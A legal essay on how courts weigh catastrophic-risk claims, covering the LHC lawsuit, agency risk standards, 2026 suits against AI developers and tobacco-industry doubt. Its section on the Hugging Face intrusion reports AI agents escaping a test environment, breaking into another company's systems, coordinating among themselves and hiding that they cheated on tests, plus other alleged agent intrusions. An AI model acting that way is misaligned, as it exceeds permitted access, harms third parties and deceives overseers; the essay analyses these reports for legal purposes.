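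No court could apply that sentence literally, since every road and power station puts human life at some risk. But the judges were right that the size of the harm should affect how much probability a court requires. Johnson found only a few cases in which a court had considered stopping an activity merely because it was dangerous. Judges dislike ruling on injuries that may never occur, and people who fear an accident can usually turn to the police or a regulator.

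### The suit to stop the Large Hadron Collider

The closest precedent for a lawsuit over human extinction concerns a physics experiment. The Large Hadron Collider, built by the European laboratory CERN under the French-Swiss border, smashes subatomic particles together. In March 2008, a few months before it was due to start, Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho sued without a lawyer in federal court in Hawaii to stop it. Scientific American's *Judge scraps lawsuit over Large Hadron Collider* describes Wagner as a retired radiation safety officer and Sancho as a Spanish science writer.

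They alleged that the collider might destroy the Earth in one of three ways. It might create a strangelet, a clump of exotic matter that would convert the planet into more of itself. It might create a microscopic black hole that would swallow the planet. Or it might create a magnetic monopole, a particle with only one magnetic pole, that would set off a runaway reaction.

The expert evidence was lopsided. Wagner and Sancho supported their case with their own affidavits. The American government, which had helped to pay for the collider, relied on Bruce Strauss, a program manager at the Department of Energy, who submitted a CERN safety report that found "no basis for any concerns". Three physicists, including the Nobel laureates Sheldon Glashow and Frank Wilczek, also submitted a written brief. The judge at first refused it because nothing showed that the physicists had helped write it, but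 considered it after they supplied affidavits. According to the Atlantic Legal Foundation (2009), which filed the physicists' appeal brief, they told the appeals court that the plaintiffs had misread the earlier brief. The plaintiffs had apparently taken something in it as support for their side. Outside the lawsuit, the astrophysicist Rainer Plaga argued in a paper that physicists could not yet rule out the black hole danger.

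The judge did not have to choose between them. Wagner and Sancho relied on a law that requires an environmental impact statement for "major Federal actions". In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al*, Judge Helen Gillmor (2008) found that the collider was not one and dismissed the case in September 2008. The United States had paid $531 million of the collider's $5.84 billion cost, about 9 percent, and had no vote at CERN. Gillmor wrote that the debate was "of concern to more than just the physicists", but that Congress had not meant the environmental law to bring it into court and that policy disagreements belonged in the political process.

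The appeals court was less sympathetic. In *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010), three Ninth Circuit judges held that Wagner lacked standing because he had shown no "credible threat of harm", only "potential adverse consequences". They added that an American impact statement would not have stopped CERN, which the plaintiffs had never properly served with the lawsuit. The decision is three pages long and does not bind later courts.

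Legal challenges in Europe also failed. Johnson reports that a Swiss court dismissed a suit because a treaty gives CERN immunity, and that the European Court of Human Rights sent a short e-mail refusing to intervene, without giving reasons. The collider began smashing protons in November 2009 and later found the Higgs boson, without any court having ruled on whether it was safe.

### Judging the physicists without redoing the physics

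Johnson thought that a court should have ruled on the collider's safety, but that the usual tools for judging expert evidence would not have helped. Testing, one of the Daubert factors, was useless because the only decisive test of Plaga's fear would have been the disaster itself. General acceptance, another factor, meant little because, according to CERN, half the world's particle physicists do their research there, so the relevant experts all had a stake in the answer.

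Weighing costs against benefits is no easier, because a judge would have to rely on guesses. Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge and legal scholar, tried it for an earlier collider on Long Island. He valued its scientific benefits at $2.1 billion, its costs at $1.7 billion and human extinction at $500 trillion after discounting, and he assumed a one in a million chance of disaster over ten years. The expected loss is $500 trillion ÷ 1,000,000, or $500 million, so the total costs exceed the benefits by $100 million. Johnson replaced two of Posner's guesses with others that he thought equally reasonable, $3 billion for the benefits and $180 trillion for extinction, and the benefits then exceeded the total costs by $1.1 billion.

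Johnson proposes that judges instead examine the people vouching for safety and the structure of their argument. He suggests four questions. Is the underlying theory new or changing quickly? How likely are ordinary mistakes in the calculations, data and assumptions? Could groupthink or wishful thinking have kept well-meaning scientists from seeing a danger? Do the people vouching for safety stand to gain from the answer? Judges and juries routinely consider questions like the last two in trials.

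Johnson found several reasons for concern at CERN. In 1999 physicists said that no accelerator in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. Two years later other physicists showed that CERN's new collider might. A CERN group replied in 2003 that any black holes would evaporate, but in 2004 a pioneer of the evaporation theory questioned it. In 2008 CERN added an argument from astronomy. Cosmic rays strike dense stars called white dwarfs with enormous energy. If such collisions made dangerous black holes, they would have destroyed certain old white dwarfs that astronomers can still see. The five people who wrote CERN's safety report all worked in its theory division. One of them had also co-written the paper behind the report's main argument with a physicist who was about to take up a visiting post at CERN. Johnson remarks that a drug company that vouched for its product this way would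 cause a scandal.

In *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Johnson adds that a judge can compare what experts say about their own project with what they say about other people's. For example, the physicist Lisa Randall called the danger from the collider "essentially nonexistent", but when she wrote about the financial crisis, she said that experts can be shortsighted and have conflicts of interest. She admitted that she did not quite know how to reconcile the two positions.

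Johnson's method is most useful for deciding how far to trust a reassurance. It cannot show how big a risk is, because a lawyer can find career interests and close friendships in any large scientific project, including the safe ones. Johnson thought a disaster very unlikely and took no position on whether a court should stop the collider. In a case about AI, a judge using the method would have to discount claims from both sides, since a company's researchers may own shares in it and some of its critics have built careers on warning about AI.

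### When the argument is less reliable than its answer

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a mathematical reason for some of this suspicion. A calculated risk is only as good as the calculation. Let *r* be the risk an expert reports, *f* the chance that the expert's argument contains a serious flaw, and *q* the chance of disaster if it does. The risk that people actually face is then

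(1 − *f*) × *r* + *f* × *q*

If *r* is one in a billion and *f* and *q* are each one in a thousand, the second term is one in a million. The true figure is therefore about a thousand times the reported one, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the expert has made a mistake.

One in a thousand is not a pessimistic estimate of the chance that a scientific argument has a serious flaw. "Probing the Improbable" cites an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if all of them were scrutinized as closely as those in top journals. It also discusses the safety case for the Long Island collider, which relied partly on the fact that cosmic rays had not destroyed the Earth. After the collider had been running for five years, two researchers pointed out that nobody would be alive to observe the Earth if cosmic rays had destroyed it, so its survival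 is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. The researchers corrected the argument and still found the risk tiny.

A defendant could object that any safety argument might contain a hidden flaw, so this reasoning would condemn everything. Ord and colleagues answer that a second, independent argument reduces the danger, and they credit CERN's 2008 analysis with using several. They add that dropping a pencil has no plausible way of destroying the world and is just as likely to save it. Their method still depends on *q*, for which they admit nobody has a good estimate, and if *q* is one in a billion, the possibility of a flaw hardly matters.

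The formula can also lower an estimate. The hospital's expert in the earlier example put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2045 at 15 percent. If there is an even chance that her argument is flawed, and the risk would be 1 percent if it is, the combined figure is 0.5 × 15 + 0.5 × 1, or 8 percent. Allowing for flawed reasoning roughly halves her estimate, but it would raise a developer's estimate of one in a billion many times over.

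Philosophers call one objection to acting on tiny probabilities "Pascal's mugging": if a minute chance of a huge loss is enough to justify action, anyone can demand anything by describing a big enough loss. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a paper on AI risk, replies that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are "very far from tiny". That is a fair answer, but it does not show that the claimed probabilities are right.

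### How much risk lets an agency act

Agencies have more freedom than plaintiffs because Congress can tell them to prevent harm before anyone can prove it. The leading case on how much risk an agency must show before it regulates is the Benzene case, *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980). The federal workplace safety agency had cut the permitted level of benzene, a chemical that causes leukaemia, from 10 parts per million to 1. The Supreme Court struck down the new limit because the agency had not first found that workers faced a "significant" risk under the old one.

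Justice Stevens wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water is clearly not a significant risk. If regularly breathing petrol fumes had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being fatal, he wrote, a reasonable person might well call the risk significant. He left the agency to decide where to draw the line between these odds, which differ by a factor of a million.

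His first example is less obvious than it looks because he gave the risk per drink. If 230 million Americans each drank five glasses a day, they would drink about 420 billion glasses a year, and at one death per billion glasses, about 420 of them would die. Any numerical threshold for risk must therefore specify whether it applies per glass, per year, per lifetime or across a whole population.

Stevens also required the agency to show that a significant risk was more likely than not. This is much easier to meet than the similar-sounding burden on a plaintiff, because the agency has to show that there is probably a one in a thousand chance of death, not that death is probable. It may use cautious assumptions to reach that figure, "risking error on the side of overprotection", in words that Johnson quotes.

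Two earlier cases concerned laws against "endangering" people. In *Reserve Mining v. EPA* (1975), a company was dumping 67,000 tons of mining waste a day into Lake Superior. The waste contained asbestos-like fibres that had reached the drinking water of Duluth, Minnesota, though nobody could show that they had made anyone ill. A trial judge had ordered the plant to close at once, but the appeals court found no imminent danger and gave the company time to move its dumping onto land. The judges conceded that harm was not more likely than not, but still required the move because the fibres raised a reasonable medical concern.

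*Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976) concerned the EPA's limits on lead in petrol. People also absorb lead from food and old paint, so the agency could not prove that exhaust fumes alone had harmed anyone. The appeals court upheld the limits by five votes to four. Judge Skelly Wright reasoned that danger depends on both probability and severity, so the law covers "a lesser risk of a greater harm" as well as a greater risk of a lesser harm. This reasoning is close to multiplying *p* by *L*, and it is the best precedent for anyone who wants to regulate an unlikely catastrophe. Congress endorsed it in 1977, when it rewrote parts of the Clean Air Act to cover pollution that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" the public.

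The judges in *Ethyl* also disagreed about their own competence. Judge David Bazelon thought it "dangerously unreliable" for "technically illiterate judges" to review scientific evidence, and preferred to check that an agency had followed a fair and open procedure. Judge Harold Leventhal replied that Congress had given judges the job of review and that they had to learn enough science to do it.

In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the nuclear regulator's instruction that its licensing boards assume buried radioactive waste would never leak. The Court wrote that a court reviewing predictions "at the frontiers of science" must generally be "at its most deferential". Judges who defer to government experts therefore accept the government's attitude to risk, whether it is cautious, as in *Ethyl*, or optimistic, as it was here.

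In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* (1984), which had told courts to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. Courts must now decide for themselves what the law means, though Congress can still expressly leave a choice to the agency. The ruling did not end deference on scientific facts. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), a case about a railway in Utah, the Supreme Court again told courts to defer to agencies' environmental assessments. So if Congress let an agency restrict AI systems that "endanger the public", judges would decide whether "endanger" covers a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe, but would mostly defer to the agency on whether the chance was that high.

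### An AI catastrophe claim

Suppose an association with 500,000 members sues in federal court to stop a company from training a more capable AI model. The association's expert estimates a 1 in 1,000 chance that the model will escape human control and kill everyone. The estimate is her own, whereas Stuart Russell's excluded opinion relied on other people's figures.

On standing, the claim looks far stronger than NRDC's. The risk to each member is 200 times as high, and the harm is death. On average, 500 members would die, compared with 2.5 cases of treatable cancer in *NRDC*. But skin cancers occur more or less independently, so NRDC's large membership made it nearly certain that at least one member would become ill. Extinction would kill every member or none, so the chance that at least one dies is still only 1 in 1,000, however many members the association has. The court in *NRDC* did not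 have to choose between considering the average number of members harmed and asking whether any member was likely to be harmed. Here, the association would have standing under the first test but not the second.

The Supreme Court has held that people can sue over a widely shared injury if it is concrete, so it does not matter that everyone else on Earth would suffer too. The association could also quote *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), in which the Court wrote of climate change that "the risk of catastrophic harm, though remote, is nevertheless real". But Massachusetts was already losing coastline to the sea, and it had special status as a state.

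The company would compare the expert's reasoning to the chain of possibilities in *Clapper*, since her scenario requires an AI system to become dangerous, escape its safeguards, resist efforts to stop it, and then kill everyone. It would also argue that a rival would soon build a similar system, so an order against one company would do little good, much as an American impact statement would not have stopped CERN. Both sides in *NRDC* accepted the same model of the risk, but here they would not agree on even a rough one. Most federal judges would probably dismiss the case. The plaintiffs in the 2026 suits to halt AI development will have to deal with these objections or their equivalents in state law.

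Even if the association established standing, it would struggle to win an injunction, because a harm with a probability of 1 in 1,000 is not "likely" under *Winter*.

An agency could do much more with the same one-in-a-thousand figure. Stevens thought a reasonable person might call a risk of that size significant, and the reasoning in *Ethyl* would allow a much lower probability for a harm this large. The agency would need a law giving it authority over AI and evidence that the risk was probably at least that high. It could gather some of that evidence itself if Congress let it demand tests and records from companies.

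### Should a court decide?

The best argument for hearing such a case is that nobody could sue or be compensated after extinction. Courts can usually wait for an injury because they can award money for it. Johnson adds that courts weigh evidence impartially and are open to anyone with a complaint. They can also make people answer questions under oath and hand over documents, which an outside critic of CERN cannot do. If courts always decline these cases, only the scientific community or company imposing a risk on everyone else gets to judge it.

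However, a court hears only from the parties to a case. Stopping an AI model might also delay medical research or give the lead to a less careful developer abroad, and the people affected would have no say. Different judges could reach opposite conclusions about the same technology. Johnson himself warns that if judges halt any project whose safety they cannot understand, frivolous objectors will be able to manipulate them. A legislature can phase in limits and revise them when the evidence changes.

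The second argument is stronger when the plaintiff has only a contested probability and wants a judge to halt a whole technology. Somebody has to decide how much risk of catastrophe is worth taking for the benefits of AI, and that is not a question of fact that experts can settle. The argument is weaker when a legislature has already set a standard. Johnson imagines a worldwide agency with binding safety rules for particle accelerators, and thinks that if CERN had broken one of those rules, getting an injunction would have been "a slam dunk". Similarly, if a law required an independent safety test before a company trained a powerful model, a judge could find that the company had skipped the test without estimating the chance of extinction.

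## Company warnings, records and incidents as evidence

A plaintiff who cannot find an expert with a defensible estimate of the risk of catastrophe can instead quote the defendant's own statements, which judges admit far more readily than expert opinions. The heads of several AI companies have warned publicly that the technology might end in disaster. In autumn 2026, nonprofit groups filed two lawsuits in San Francisco that use the companies' statements and reports against them.

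### Why a company's own words come in against it

Under Rule 801 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party's statement is not hearsay when the other side offers it against that party as an "opposing-party statement". Courts exclude most hearsay because nobody can cross-examine an absent speaker. A company has little basis for that objection when the statement is its own, and it can call its chief executive to explain what he meant.

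The speaker does not need expertise, a method or even first-hand knowledge. Rule 702 applies to witnesses who testify as experts, and a remark in an old interview is not testimony. The committee that drafted Rule 801 wrote that "no guarantee of trustworthiness is required" for these statements.

In *Mahlandt v. Wild Canid Survival & Research Center* (1978), an employee of a wolf research centre kept a wolf in his yard. A neighbour heard screams and saw the wolf standing over a three-year-old boy, but was too far away to see whether it bit him. The employee did not see the incident, but he left a note for the centre's president saying that the wolf had bitten a child. The trial judge excluded the note because the employee had no first-hand knowledge, and the jury found for the defendants. The appeals court reversed and held that the note was admissible against both the employee and the centre.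 The minutes of a board meeting about the incident were admissible only against the centre, because the board did not speak for the employee.

Stuart Russell's extinction figures were hearsay because he was relaying other people's guesses. If Musk's lawyers had instead offered an estimate that Altman gave as OpenAI's chief executive, a hearsay objection would have failed, though the judge would probably still have excluded it because the trial was not about catastrophe. A chief executive's off-hand guess can therefore be admitted without any defence, even though a professor may not repeat a number he cannot defend. The rule exists to be fair between the parties, so admitting a guess does not show that it is accurate.

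### The November 2026 suit to halt frontier development

On November 12, 2026, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in a California state court. The groups want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026).

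They rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A plaintiff can use it to enforce other laws, and a judge decides the case without a jury. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful:

- letting AI systems improve themselves
- developing AGI or superintelligence
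- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

The plaintiffs also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, which means harming the public's health or its enjoyment of property. As of November 13, Bot Mutiny had found no court response from the companies and no ruling.

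Since 2004, private plaintiffs suing under this law have had to show that they lost money or property, though the state's attorney general does not. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat from AI. The California Supreme Court accepted this kind of loss in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), in which a doctors' association had spent staff time responding to an insurer's policy. The spending must respond to a threat to the group's existing mission and cannot be preparation for the lawsuit. Federal courts have become much less receptive to this argument since the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024).

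The nonprofits may therefore establish standing by proving how their staff spent their time, without proving any probability of extinction. That probability will matter later, because California judges generally want to see a reasonable probability of future harm before they issue an injunction.

### Whose words count against which company

Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* quotes a 2015 remark by Altman that AI "will probably most likely lead to the end of the world". He added that in the meantime there would be "great companies created". The complaint also quotes a February 2015 blog post in which he called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

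Both statements predate OpenAI's founding in December 2015, so Altman cannot have been speaking for the company. The rule would admit them against Altman himself, but the nonprofits did not sue him. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed in June over the safety of ChatGPT, does name him as a defendant, so his old remarks are easier to use there, if they are relevant.

The plaintiffs have a similar difficulty with Elon Musk, who in 2014 compared developing AI to "summoning the demon." He was already SpaceX's chief executive, but SpaceX was then a rocket company and he was not talking about its business.

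Dario Amodei's statement is much more useful to the plaintiffs. In 2025, as chief executive of Anthropic, he put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25 percent. That statement should be admissible against Anthropic, but it is not admissible against Google or Meta because Amodei does not speak for his competitors. The judge will have to consider the evidence against each company separately. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg gave no probability, but he listed "making sure humanity maintains control over superintelligence" among several concerns. The plaintiffs' evidence from Google is a research paper by its DeepMind laboratory, which described harms that could "permanently destroy humanity" and said that AGI could plausibly arrive by 2030.

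California's rule is narrower than the federal one for less senior employees. In federal court, almost anything an employee says about her job while she holds it can be used against her employer. In California, the company must have authorised her to speak about the subject, so in practice the rule mostly covers senior staff. A worried engineer's message to a colleague might not qualify, although a judge could admit it for another purpose, such as showing that someone had warned the company.

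The plaintiffs also have to prove that the executives said these things. They cite news articles for several of the quotations, which raises a hearsay problem because an article is a reporter's out-of-court statement. A recording would solve that problem, as would the company's admission that the quotation is accurate.

A judge can still exclude a party's statement as unfairly prejudicial, for example if it might frighten jurors. In a trial without a jury, the judge is more likely to admit the 2015 joke about great companies and give it almost no weight.

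### Anthropic's warning to investors

The plaintiffs' most recent quotation is from a registration statement, which a company files before it sells shares to the public. Anthropic filed the statement with the federal securities regulator on November 10, two days before the suit. In it, Anthropic warned that "the scale of harm that could result from a catastrophic AI-related incident" might be too great for the whole insurance industry to cover.

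A securities filing deserves more weight than an interview because lawyers review every sentence and investors can sue if it misleads them. But investors sue over omitted dangers and hardly ever over excessive warnings, so companies list almost anything that could go wrong. Anthropic's filing is good evidence that the company considers a catastrophe possible and important enough to mention.

Anthropic's sentence about insurers is poor evidence that a catastrophe is likely, because it is about the size of the harm and not its probability. An asteroid strike would also bankrupt every insurer, however unlikely it is. Amodei's 25 percent is a probability, but of things going "really, really badly," which could mean many things short of extinction.

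### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran an unreleased model without some of the safeguards it uses on its public products, to test how well the model could carry out cyberattacks. It ran the model as thousands of agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves. The agents were supposed to stay inside a closed test environment, but some got out and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. There they obtained confidential information and took control of parts of the company's systems. According to the November plaintiffs, OpenAI did not find out until days later.

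Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, testified that OpenAI launched about 10,000 agents, that roughly 1,200 exchanged messages on a shared board, and that about 700 took part in compromising Hugging Face. They also spent days trying to hide that they had cheated on their tests (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

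On September 29, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit law group, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach under the same Unfair Competition Law. Hugging Face itself did not sue. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, is also one of the lawyers in the November case. LASST alleges that OpenAI broke California's computer crime law, which forbids knowingly accessing someone's computers without permission. It seeks a court order against further unauthorised access and similar practices, but no money. It says it was harmed because its staff diverted "dozens of hours" to briefing regulators and others about the incident, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

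OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri called the Hugging Face episode "a serious incident" and said the company had taken several actions in response, but he called the lawsuit "completely without merit".

LASST's case does not depend on a forecast, so it is far easier to prove than the November one. The hard part is proving that OpenAI acted "knowingly". A California law in force since January 2026 stops a defendant from arguing that its AI "autonomously caused the harm", but LASST must still prove what people at OpenAI knew. According to *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026), LASST alleges that employees or officers had actual knowledge or were wilfully blind. It points out that OpenAI took a compromised internal system offline on July 5 and restarted the tests on July 7, three days before the agents began hacking Hugging Face. OpenAI may also argue that the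 new law covers only harm "to the plaintiff", and that the agents harmed Hugging Face, not LASST.

Much of LASST's account comes from a technical report that OpenAI published on August 26. OpenAI can hardly dispute its own report, and people with access to the records wrote it after the event, so it is better evidence than anything an executive has told an interviewer. METR published a separate report the same day, but it is not OpenAI's statement unless OpenAI adopted it. Under *People v. Sanchez* (2016), an expert in a California court cannot simply recite the facts of a case from someone else's report, so LASST would probably have to call METR's researchers as witnesses.

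The agents also left written evidence. METR found reasoning in which some described their conduct as "out of scope and unethical". The hearsay rule covers statements by people, so it usually doesn't apply to a machine's output. But a judge would need an expert to explain whether such text shows what caused an agent's behaviour or only resembles what a person who felt guilty would write.

More records may surface. In August, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve everything relating to the intrusion (MLex, *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials*, 2026), and Alabama issued a subpoena, a legally binding demand for information. The preservation demand was a sensible precaution, since Tesla had deleted crash data in the Florida case. Companies' internal records can matter more than anything they publish, as they did in the tobacco litigation.

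### Are the warnings marketing?

A chief executive who says his product might end the world is also calling it extraordinarily powerful. That may attract investors and recruits, and it may persuade governments to write rules that only large companies can afford to follow. He may also be guessing, since running an AI company does not make someone good at forecasting. Amodei, for example, has published no method for his 25 percent estimate that another researcher could check.

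An executive's warning about AI is weaker evidence of danger if such warnings are also good for business. Suppose a judge starts out thinking there is a 10 percent chance that the danger is serious, which is odds of 1 to 9. She believes an executive would warn the public 90 percent of the time if the danger were serious and 60 percent of the time if it were not. Hearing the warning multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, which raises the probability to only about 14 percent. Suppose she instead reads an internal memo of a kind that a company would write 50 percent of the time if the danger were serious and 5 percent of the time otherwise. The memo multiplies the original odds by 10, which raises the probability to about 53 percent. Warnings from five executives would not help much more than a warning from one, since they have the same incentives and read the same research.

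The plaintiffs can partly answer the objection that these warnings were marketing. Altman and Musk were warning about AI before they had an AI company to promote, although they founded OpenAI soon afterwards and fear of AI was part of its appeal. But these early remarks, which are the hardest to dismiss as marketing, are also the most difficult to use against the companies.

Companies' warnings are weak evidence that AI is dangerous but strong evidence that the companies knew it might be. A company that dismisses its warnings as marketing admits that it misled people about its product, which could itself be an unfair practice. According to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* (2026), the nonprofits claim that the companies are "knowingly" building technology that poses catastrophic risks. The executives' statements can help prove that the companies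 knew of the risks, but proving that the risks exist requires other evidence.

The rule on opposing-party statements also applies to the companies' critics. Public Citizen's *Big Tech Sends Hypocritical AI 'Warning' Letter* attacked a joint letter in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others warned of AI-enabled cyberattacks. The companies can quote that piece against Public Citizen, but it would help them little, because it accused them of fighting safeguards, not of inventing the danger.

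### From an incident to a catastrophe

Incidents can be evidence of risk whether or not anyone's warnings were sincere. Besides the Hugging Face incident, the November plaintiffs allege that AI agents tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, got into an Australian government healthcare database, sent a false report to the Philadelphia police, and bypassed a paywall to reach Georgia's vote counts. The first two alleged incidents involved OpenAI's systems and the other two Anthropic's, so they add little to the case against Google, Meta and SpaceX.

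If the accounts are right, the Hugging Face incident is an example of loss of control, and it shows that AI agents can leave a test environment and attack strangers' computers without being told to. It also shows that a leading company failed to contain its own model and was slow to notice.

It does not show how often this happens. About 7 percent of the agents (700 of 10,000) took part, but they were sharing messages, so their decisions were not independent. To estimate the rate, an expert would need to know how many similar tests ended without trouble. OpenAI can also point out that it had switched off safeguards and was testing the model's ability to hack, so the result may not apply to the products it sells.

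Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, called the evidence that AI systems circumvent safety controls credible and the claims about existential threats speculative. It is hard to infer the second from the first. If 10,000 incidents a year each cause $1,000 of damage, and incidents become ten times rarer with each tenfold increase in damage, one incident a year will cause about $10 million of damage. If they instead become a hundred times rarer, an incident that large will happen about once in 10,000 years. The small incidents look the same in both cases, so even a perfect count of the thousands that companies are investigating would not show which pattern is right. Extinction might also require abilities that no current model has.

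The November plaintiffs still need experts for most of their case, including to establish what the agents did and why, and to show that more capable models are likely to behave worse. In the Tesla trial, Judge Bloom admitted only tests that were "substantially similar" to the crash. A judge who takes that approach may see little resemblance between bypassing a paywall and human extinction. The plaintiffs also assert that no reliable method exists for controlling these systems, which is a technical claim about a whole field. Russell could testify to something close to that, since he has called safety "an unsolved scientific problem" under oath.

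The nonprofits will also have to show that an order would help. After Florida asked a judge in September to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, the company said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards in place. Florida's request was still pending in mid-November, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). OpenAI can argue that its pause makes an injunction unnecessary, and the nonprofits can reply that a company that paused voluntarily can resume at any time.

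## Tobacco: paid experts and manufactured doubt

Cigarette makers' own words also helped to defeat them, though most of those words were private. For more than forty years the companies told the public that nobody had proved smoking dangerous, while their staff accepted in memos that it was. Campaigners and lawyers now often compare AI companies to cigarette makers.

### What counts as manufactured doubt

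Manufactured doubt is uncertainty that an interested party promotes to delay a legal or political decision. The purpose matters more than whether each statement is false. "More research is needed" is true of almost any subject, but a company manufactures doubt if it says this to delay a law when its own scientists consider the question settled.

An expert can take industry money and be wrong without manufacturing doubt, if he believes what he says and gives reasons that others can test. In the late 1950s R. A. Fisher, a founder of modern statistics who took consulting fees from the tobacco industry, suggested that a gene might make people both want to smoke and develop lung cancer. He was wrong, but his argument could be tested, and Jerome Cornfield and colleagues answered it in 1959. Smokers had about nine times the lung cancer risk of nonsmokers. If a gene explained all of the difference,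 it would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers. If 10 percent of nonsmokers carried the gene, at least 90 percent of smokers would have to carry it, and if 20 percent of nonsmokers did, the explanation would be impossible.

A defence lawyer who tells jurors that the plaintiff has not met her burden of proof is engaged in ordinary advocacy, and everyone knows who pays him. He would cross the line if he hid his client's role in producing the evidence, or presented a scientific question as open when his client privately considered it settled. Fraud is a narrower category, because it requires knowing deception. The appeals court that upheld the fraud ruling against the tobacco companies said it was not dealing with "accidental falsehoods or sincere attempts to persuade", as quoted in *Compromise or Capitulation?*, a critique of the 2009 law that gave a federal agency power over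 tobacco.

A study paid for by an interested company can be right, since the money doesn't change the data. But a company can mislead people with honest studies by choosing which ones they see. Suppose a product is harmful and each study has an 80 percent chance of detecting the harm. A company that pays for ten studies can expect about two to miss it. If it publishes only those two, readers will get the wrong answer even though both results are genuine.

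### From the Frank Statement to the witness stand

Two surgeons linked smoking to lung cancer in 1939, and a leading medical journal published further evidence in 1950. According to the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit in *United States v. Philip Morris USA Inc.* (2009), the presidents of five cigarette companies met in 1953 to plan a response and hired a public relations firm. They agreed that no company would advertise its brand as less likely to cause, in the firm's words, "you-know-what". Without that agreement, a company could have gained customers by claiming its cigarettes were safer, which would have conceded that other cigarettes were dangerous.

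*Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* recounts how the firm's head, John Hill, persuaded the executives that funding science would serve them better than shunning it. On January 4, 1954, the companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" as a full-page advertisement in newspapers across the country. They said there was no proof that smoking caused lung cancer, and promised to support disinterested research and tell the public the results.

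In 1954 the first claim was arguable, but the promise of disinterested research was harder to defend. Judge Gladys Kessler, who heard the federal government's case against the companies, concluded in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* (2006) that scientists did not reach a consensus until the Surgeon General's report of 1964. But she also found that the companies had privately recognised the growing evidence before then.

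To carry it out, the companies created the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, later the Council for Tobacco Research. An advisory board of outside scientists awarded grants, many for respectable work on the biology of cancer that had little to do with whether cigarettes caused it. This work gave the council credibility. The council also paid for "special projects", in which company lawyers had a large role. The appeals court described evidence that these projects were meant to produce favourable results and witnesses for lawsuits.

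A scientist who had received such a grant could later testify as a researcher in the field, and jurors might not learn how the research began. In a passage of her opinion that Mooney quotes in *Seven Days to Go*, Kessler wrote that lawyers told scientists what to study, vetted their papers, and found "friendly" witnesses, whom they supported with grants and paid enormous fees. She wrote that the lawyers often hid the relationship.

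The companies prepared witnesses for lawmakers too. At the 1965 hearings on warning labels, Congress heard from doctors and scientists, many recruited by the industry's lawyers, who said the case against cigarettes was unproved. According to *British American Tobacco ghost-wrote reports on tobacco advertising bans*, J. J. Boddewyn, a marketing professor, later agreed to testify before a committee of New Zealand's parliament for $10,000 plus travel, including business-class airfare. The paper also found that he had not disclosed his industry ties in reports he produced in 1983 and 1986, so legislators who read only those reports could not take the ties into account. In 1989 he wrote that he was biased because he had been a paid expert for the industry.

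When researchers began to study secondhand smoke, tobacco companies set up the Center for Indoor Air Research to fund work that would appear independent. *A Good Personal Scientific Relationship* describes how Philip Morris also planned regional teams of "independent" experts abroad, overseen by a coordinating scientist and American lawyers.

Fred Panzer of the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying group, wrote in a 1972 memo that the strategy for nearly twenty years had been "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it". SourceWatch quotes the memo from Kessler's opinion.

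### Why "not proven" persuaded people

Between 1954 and 1994, smokers and their families filed more than 800 claims against tobacco companies. Juries heard roughly two dozen of them and found for the plaintiff in two, but appeals courts overturned both verdicts.

Part of the explanation is that "proven" means different things in science and in court. Many scientists hesitate to call any theory conclusively proven, so an expert could say, without seeming dishonest, that the link between smoking and cancer was not proven. In a civil trial, however, "not proven" means that a claim is no more likely to be true than false. A juror who understood the expert's statement in that legal sense would find for the company.

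The statistics were strong enough to meet the legal standard. If smoking multiplies the risk of lung cancer by ten, the chance that it caused a given smoker's cancer is (10 − 1)/10, or 90 percent. But company lawyers could point to smokers who lived to ninety and to people who died of lung cancer without ever smoking. They could also point out that no one could describe in detail how smoke caused a tumour. Researchers did not show until 1996 that a chemical in smoke damages a cancer-suppressing gene at the same spots where lung tumours often have mutations.

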